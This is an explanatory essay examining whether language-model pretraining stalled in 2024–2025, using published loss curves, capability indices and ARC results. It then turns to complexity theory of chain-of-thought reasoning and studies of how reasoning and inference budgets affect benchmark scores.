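Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In late 2024, journalists and some prominent researchers began to say that it had stopped yielding improvements. They had much less evidence than the meteorologists, who could run a simulation twice and watch the results diverge. The leading companies did not publish their models' losses, so outsiders had to judge from leaks, product launches and benchmark scores. OpenAI and Anthropic released their loss curves in November and December 2026, so we can now compare the claim with them.

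### What people claimed

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg followed with similar reports about Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that "there is no wall".

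"Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," Sutskever said at a conference that December, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to learn from. He expected progress to continue by other means, such as text written by models and more computation when models answer. Earlier that year, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. It expected developers to exhaust that stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

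Two launches in 2025 seemed to confirm the pessimism. In February, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. It was priced at 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input tokens and 15 times as much for output tokens. Altman warned that it would not "crush benchmarks", and OpenAI removed it from its API in July. GPT-5 followed in August, and many users found it little better than the models they already had.

People who spoke of a wall could mean any of these claims:

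- The pretraining loss had stopped falling.
- The loss was still falling, but models were no longer becoming more useful as a result.
- Developers were running out of text or money.

Each of the three claims could be true without the others. A loss curve can settle the first, but the second requires a separate measure of usefulness. The third would be a resource limit.

### The loss curves

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the first curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He proposed that developers use the loss to agree on common safety limits. He described pretraining as building a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to building a predictor, because a token to which the model assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits to record.

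The loss he reported, log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token),

where T is the number of tokens in the test text and p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. The losses in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each into the probability of a typical correct token.

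| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences matter more than their size suggests because they apply to every token. A model with a loss of 0.76 could compress the test code into 23% less space than GPT-3.5 could.

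Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published losses for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the improvement from February to November 2026 would have taken more than five years. The ratio is uncertain, as other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

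The earlier line hides a plateau. It falls by about 0.08 over its whole length, which is no more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The people who talked about a wall in 2024 had therefore noticed a real slowdown, because pretraining loss had nearly stopped improving for most of the models that OpenAI sold between 2023 and 2025.

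GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI had not reached the limit of its method. It was larger than its predecessors, and its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So in early 2025 OpenAI already knew how to get a lower loss, but at a price few customers would pay. The plateau in its other models was at least partly due to what OpenAI could afford to serve to millions of users.

The second curve makes a ceiling on pretraining in general even less likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's losses in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which brought another large drop. Faisal (2026) explains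 in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that one can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because Anthropic used different test data and units. METR's researchers found that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A limit of the task, or of pretraining as a method, should have affected both companies.

Neither curve shows where the true floor is. Some tokens in a program are arbitrary, such as a name the programmer chose, so no predictor could bring the loss to zero. Pachocki expects the loss to fall to 0.70 or lower, and nobody has published an estimate of the irreducible error on OpenAI's test set.

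Scaling laws also predicted that loss would fall slowly. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, using ten times the computing power, divided optimally between model size and training data, removes only about 30% of the loss above the asymptote. A developer who expected each tenfold increase to reduce the loss by as much as the last would have concluded that pretraining had hit a wall even if the scaling law held perfectly.

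### How capability rose while the loss stayed flat

Usefulness is harder to measure than loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores for OpenAI's models come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, whose data end in December 2025.

| Model | Released | Score | Trained to reason at length |
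|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | no |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128 | no |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137 | no |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152 | yes |

GPT-4o and o3 are the most informative pair. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had almost equal pretraining losses, but o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4o scored 127. (Scores shift slightly when Epoch updates the index.) The 22-point gap is about three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and much of it came from reinforcement learning, the stage that follows pretraining.

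Suppose a pretrained model gets a certain calculation right once in 20 attempts, and a program can check the answer. The program identifies the correct attempt, and reinforcement learning makes similar reasoning more likely. After training on many such problems, the model routinely writes out intermediate steps, checks them and starts again when something looks wrong. This training may add little knowledge, but it makes the model use its existing knowledge far more reliably.

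Longer reasoning helps because errors compound over many steps. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it reaches the right answer in about 35% of attempts. If the model learns to correct half of its errors, each step is right 95% of the time and the success rate rises to about 60%. This can happen without any change in the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

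The published losses could not have shown any of this. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, because developers measure it on the raw model. According to Techkoll, he adds that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. Pachocki also notes that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. So the loss curve could stay flat between 2023 and 2025 while models improved rapidly, and the index suggests that this happened.

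The table also helps explain the disappointment with GPT-4.5. It scored about nine points above the GPT-4o of May 2024, so a lower loss did go with greater capability. The margins of error are wide, at 131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 118 to 131 for that version of GPT-4o, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. However, o1 had reached 142 two months before GPT-4.5 came out, so customers compared an expensive new model with a reasoning model that was already better on most tests. The people who built GPT-4.5 had aimed instead for lower loss on unseen text, which they preferred to benchmark scores as a measure of success, according to an interview summarised in Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

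GPT-5 similarly looked like a small step to people who had used o3, because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement over GPT-4 in earlier models. GPT-5 was three points ahead of o3, which had appeared four months earlier, and 24 points ahead of GPT-4.

Across the industry, the index rose faster after the supposed wall than before it. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. It links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The estimated date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, but dates estimated from such scattered data are rough. METR's estimate of how long a task an AI agent can complete began growing 40% faster around October 2024, which fits that explanation better.

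Not every measure sped up. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, rose at a constant rate. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, the post-2024 gains are partly specific to the kinds of work developers trained for.

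### How much progress came from outside pretraining?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to separate the contribution of pretraining from everything else. He used 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text written after all of them had finished training. Then he fitted the capability score as a linear function of that loss and the release date:

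score ≈ c − k·(loss) + 6.9·(years).

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Its last term means that scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0) among models with equally good pretraining. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) did not require a lower loss.

The other half presumably came from better pretraining, which is evidence against a wall in 2025 even outside the two companies that published their curves. But nineteen models is a small sample, and some of the older models may have differed from the newer ones in ways other than loss and date. Ivanov doubts that the proportion would be the same for the leading closed models.

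An outsider could have made the same kind of measurement in 2024 by testing successive generations of models on fresh text. Dozens of models with public parameters already existed, and the tests would have needed only a few processors. The results would have shown whether pretraining had stalled everywhere or only in certain products, though not what was happening inside OpenAI.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

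The published data do not show why OpenAI's curve turned down so sharply in February 2026. Plotting losses against time does not separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would still like to see the losses plotted against computing power. If the points then lay on one smooth curve, OpenAI would simply have started using more computing power. A new, lower curve would indicate a better method.

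gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the least dramatic explanation. This pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the underlying problems, it could apply all the research that had accumulated in the meantime and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next five or six months left time for another big training run, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four.

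gw regards this as the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. It accounts well for the long flat stretch before the break, and it fits the contrast with Anthropic, whose loss had never flattened in the same way. It also makes a prediction. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, the loss should return to a slower decline. Nine months of data are too few to tell.

AI-assisted research is the more important possibility. If models now do much of the work of designing and testing new training methods, the decline could continue or steepen. The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which had access to confidential material. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to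 3 times, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires a doubling that AI can plausibly explain.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding is also about Anthropic, but the sharpest break is in OpenAI's curve. METR's researchers also see Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but that change is less clear.

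In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation for Anthropic's progress in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that began in 2024. On the capability index, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody attributed the earlier doubling to AI-assisted research, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Most people attributed it to reasoning training, and Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. This is a serious objection to using the index as evidence of AI-assisted research. However, reasoning training cannot explain the break in OpenAI's loss, because developers measure the loss before that training begins.

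Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI trends, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the test text, which is all code. OpenAI's newer models train on more code than the older ones did, so they could improve greatly on this text and much less on everything else. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, which makes it easier for quirks in the chosen files to affect the results.

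Ivanov's measurements count somewhat against this objection. His models' losses on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed when he switched between them. But each of these was a mixture of three datasets, and losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly. OpenAI used just one dataset. A strong correlation among open models also doesn't rule out a change in OpenAI's own training data in early 2026. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

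Mowshowitz raises another possible distortion. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4 reads a file as 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 910/900, or 1.01. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were, and the plateau would hide some improvement. The drop in 2026 would be unaffected unless the tokenizer changed again.

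These explanations can all be partly right. A backlog of research fits the timing best, and it does not require AI systems to have done any of the research, though models may have helped turn old ideas into working code. Only the artefact explanation would mean that progress in pretraining had not really accelerated, and even then Anthropic's curve would still be evidence that it had not stopped.

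### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index turned upwards in February 2026, although one might expect capability scores to do so if the loss fell seven times as fast from that month. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a reason in a research note dated 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes.

They think a model's score depends on how well its pretrained base predicts text and how effectively it uses many output tokens to work through a problem. Both indices let models write at length, so improving either ability raises the score. The balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. From 2024 to 2025, better use of long answers would have raised the scores while the loss barely changed. In 2026, better pretraining would have contributed more, so the scores could keep rising steadily even though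 the main source of the gains had changed.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. It would be fairly easy to test by running old and new models with a strict limit on output tokens. If METR is right, the scores should then rise less in 2024 and show a clearer break in 2026. The straight line on WeirdML, where models have few attempts, agrees with the first half of that prediction, although limiting attempts is not the same as limiting tokens.

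A simpler possibility is that equal reductions in loss do not bring equal gains on an index built from benchmark scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers can forecast the next model's loss much better than its capabilities.

### Text, money and computing power

Sutskever's argument that there is only one internet is the part of the wall claim that the new curves do least to settle. The stock of human writing is finite and grows slowly, but Epoch's central estimate of its size was about 20 times the 15 trillion or so tokens on which Meta had trained its Llama 3 models in 2024. When developers balance model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the text they need grows with the square root of computing power, so 20 times the text would support roughly 400 times the computing power.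 On these figures, the limit on text was approaching in late 2024 but probably had not caused the plateau that people had noticed by then.

Counting tokens also leaves out how much a model can learn from each one. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this with small models. They took the best publicly known training recipe and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes. Much of the improvement in text came from new ways of extracting and filtering it, so developers could get better training text from the same internet.

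The result supports both sides of the argument. It means that a fixed stock of text does not imply a fixed limit on performance. But if better data has been the main source of progress, running out of ways to improve it would be a more serious setback. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, about a millionth of the amount used for GPT-4-class models, and the balance may be different at that scale. It also tested filtering of abundant text, which is a different problem from replacing text that has run out.

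Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that people often overestimate how much computing power the company's models take to train, 机器之心 reports. By his account, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times as much. A forecaster who assumed that progress required ever larger training runs, and calculated when the money for them would run out, would have been extrapolating the wrong quantity.

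Finding a better algorithm still takes money because it requires many experiments, and the cost of a final training run doesn't include them. A company could therefore reach a resource limit in research even if it could afford each training run.

Reasoning adds a cost every time someone uses the model. GPT-4.5 was expensive because each token came from a very large network. A reasoning model may cost less per token, but it writes many more tokens. Ord has argued that the cost of AI is rising exponentially along with the length of the tasks it can do, and that some models' hourly costs are close to those of human workers. A model that scores highly on a task may still be too expensive for a business to use.

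Spending on reinforcement learning also cannot grow faster than everything else indefinitely. Until 2024 developers spent little on it compared with pretraining, so they could multiply that spending many times without building much new hardware. A contributor to the 2025 discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that it had almost caught up in some models, and that the resulting acceleration would be a one-time gain, moving the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The argument about costs is sound, since a stage that already takes half the budget can at most double its share. But the forecast had not yet come true by December 2026. Neither of the two capability indices had slowed, possibly because pretraining began to improve again just as the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were due to run out.

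## Reasoning tests: limits set by one-pass answers and by the test's budget

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, helps explain why language models improved so much in 2024 and 2025 by reasoning at length before answering. A model that has to answer at once probably has a method ceiling on some simple tasks, and writing out intermediate steps removes that ceiling.

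### What a model can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, say 80. To produce one token, it runs the text through each layer once. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time but needs the results of the layer before it. So the model performs 80 sequential steps per token, whether the question has ten words or 10,000.

Having a fixed number of layers makes some tasks hard for a network. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a list of swaps, such as "first and fourth, second and fifth". A person follows the ball one swap at a time. A network can take a shortcut by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, but it needs another round each time the list doubles in length. If there is no better shortcut, any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list.

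Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) give the formal version in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Earlier work, including their own, had proved that one-pass transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A problem is in this class if a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length. Each unit in the circuit can take a vote of its inputs, much as a perceptron does, and the number of units may grow no faster than some power of the input's length. These circuits closely resemble the multilayer networks without loops that Minsky wanted people to study.

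Complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes both the ball-and-cups task and the task of finding whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point to another. Nobody has proved this, so the limit is less certain than Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons. The limit also concerns how difficulty grows with the length of the list, and doesn't rule out solving a list of any particular length. A list of 1,000 swaps needs only about ten rounds of pairing, which could probably fit within 80 layers. A large model that loses track of the ball after 50 swaps has more likely failed to learn the shortcut than reached this limit.

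### How written steps remove the limit

After a model writes a token, it can read that token on its next pass. In the cups task, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap. The number of sequential steps then grows with the length of the answer.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this adds. If t(n) is the number of intermediate tokens a transformer may write for an input of n tokens, then

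TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME\*(t(n)² + n²).

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems a transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The asterisk means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. So a transformer can match t steps of ordinary computation by writing t tokens, and a computer can reproduce anything the transformer does in roughly t² steps when t is at least n.

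The proof builds a transformer that imitates the machine. The transformer uses the tokens it writes as memory, and each token records the machine's internal state, the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves along its memory tape. The transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, then looks up the last symbol the machine wrote there, which is the symbol the machine reads next.

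| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more at most, with no known problem where it helps |
| In proportion to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups |
| In proportion to n² | Also whether a route exists through one-way links |
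| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The last row comes from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to look up earlier tokens) and a slightly more flexible normalisation step than usual. They show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. The idealised transformer also never makes errors.

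### The ARC tests

François Chollet, then at Google, published the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, and because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, memorised answers help little.

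| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | Best contest entry | about 20% |
| 2023 | Best contest entry | 33% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| November 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, smaller budget | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, about 172 times the computing | 87.5% |

The contest entries and the language models were tested on different hidden puzzles, so small gaps between their scores mean little. The contest entries also went beyond answering in one pass. Early entries searched through many possible programs, and several of the best in 2024 retrained a model on each puzzle's examples.

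ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the o3 result on 20 December 2024. OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in o3's training, so reasoning may not account for the whole jump. But models that answered without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of better pretraining. They probably failed because a solver needs to propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another, which is hard to do in one pass. TC⁰ is not a good explanation, since the grids are small.

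The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best contest entry scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed 85%. Contest entries run on a small computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better methods and models rather than larger budgets.

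ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled when the newer GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly, because it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. They traced much of the failure to the test's *harness*, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves.

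OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching to a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised old material when the record grew too long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The theory of written steps suggests why keeping the reasoning helps. If a model's notes are its working memory, deleting them between moves makes it start again each time.

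GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own interface (EconoTimes, 2026). By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter. NVIDIA (2026) reported raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it in a larger agent system, although the two figures may come from different sets of games.

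The 37-point gap between Astra's scores is evidence of a measurement ceiling. A standard harness is still useful because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, but its scores in early 2026 were poor evidence of what language models could not do.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported a limit on reasoning models themselves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

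The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models also began to write less near that size, although they had tokens left. Supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

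*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The original study had counted such cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that long solutions might not fit within the models' token limits. At ten tokens per move, Tower of Hanoi needs about 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and about 82,000 with 13. When Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook example, so the result showed that the models knew the method but didn't show that they could carry it out.

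Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, but most of the collapse remained. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around the 40th. After correcting an error in his own calculation, Lawsen agreed that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. Stopping early may explain some short answers, but not wrong moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that a 30,000-token limit never cut off an answer in its Tower of Hanoi tests.

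The River Crossing result held up less well. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. Gemini reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a boat for two. The models in Apple's study had mostly failed from three pairs upwards. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three remained difficult, probably because few sequences of crossings work. On the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini still failed at about eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

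### Small errors that look like a collapse

One explanation for the remaining failures is that small errors build up. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested three models on the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks were numbered in random order so that memorised solutions would not help, and the models were given a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, even though the models did not have to work out a strategy.

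Raju and Netrapalli suggest that a model's attention is slightly off at each step, and that it writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. They derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers: r, the rate at which noise builds up, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)).

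With an invented value of r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. The process is the same at every length, although on a graph the drop looks like a sudden loss of ability.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked when Raju and Netrapalli told the model which method to use. They suspect the model had been switching methods for numbers of different lengths. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smoothly falling curves, so the fit alone is modest evidence for their account of attention. The Tower of Hanoi result is stronger evidence against a failure of planning, because the prompt contained the plan.

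Their account also fits a result that Shojaee and colleagues used against critics. DeepSeek-R1 normally chooses each token partly at random. Turning this off did not prevent the collapse, which came one disk sooner. If imprecise attention causes the errors, we would not expect removing the randomness to fix them.

If slips are the problem, checking each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. Each call to a language model saw the current position and made one move. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other, and it discarded replies with signs of confusion, such as the wrong format. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right move wins with probability

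1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, requiring a three-vote lead for every move gives about a 34% chance of completing a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Requiring a four-vote lead raises this to 99%. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, which is why the system throws out suspicious replies. Fairly small models without reasoning training were enough.

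The eight-disk limit was therefore a ceiling on one way of using the models. Apple's finding still supports a narrower claim, that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in one continuous answer, even when they had enough tokens and knew the method. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar limits on nine families of puzzles, with GPT-5 Pro among the models tested. The voting system is also limited, because Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, and many real tasks don't divide into steps so neatly.

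### What larger answer budgets add

Token limits mattered little for eight disks, but they matter a lot on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these limits for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The study covers seven benchmarks and 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six models took the five main tests. The results for the other two tests, both on cybersecurity, came from earlier experiments with nearly the same set-up, one with ten models and the other with five.

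The researchers allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main tests, and 50 to 100 million on the cybersecurity ones. That is 10 to 1,000 times the default budgets of typical benchmarks. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if it kept repeating itself. The model made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions, and learned whether its answers were right in only one of them.

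The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the largest in common use to the largest the researchers tried. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which uses its own points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain with feedback | Gain without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
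| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets are already large, and the new ones were less than twice their size. HealthBench shows a clearer plateau, since 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

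McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, at the largest budget, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on a set of 71 hacking challenges. In a long simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons: Claude Sonnet 4.5 could get no further, while the newer Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 stages.

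Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of six models had levelled off by 5 million tokens, but none had by the usual 64,000. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget.

Even the HealthBench plateau depends on how the model uses its tokens. Dividing the same token budget among ten separate attempts, instead of one long attempt, raised the share of HealthBench questions with at least one passing answer from 50% to 78%. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, while the other three tests gained only three to six points. A user would still need a way to pick the best of the ten answers.

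Gains from feedback also call for caution. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 without it. Much of the extra search consisted of many short answers, so some of the gain may come from guessing. Some of the exam's answer keys are also wrong, and on those questions a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong and has to keep trying until it matches the error. Such feedback is most realistic for tasks like programming, where a developer can run the code to check it.

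McFadyen and colleagues found that small fixed budgets increasingly understate what newer models can do. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its attempts succeeded. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved those tasks more consistently on five, but they used fewer tokens on only four. A test that stops early therefore misses some of the harder problems that newer models can solve with more time. On all five main tests, however, newer models gained less from dividing their budget among separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the more recent models did slightly worse with separate attempts than with a single long one.

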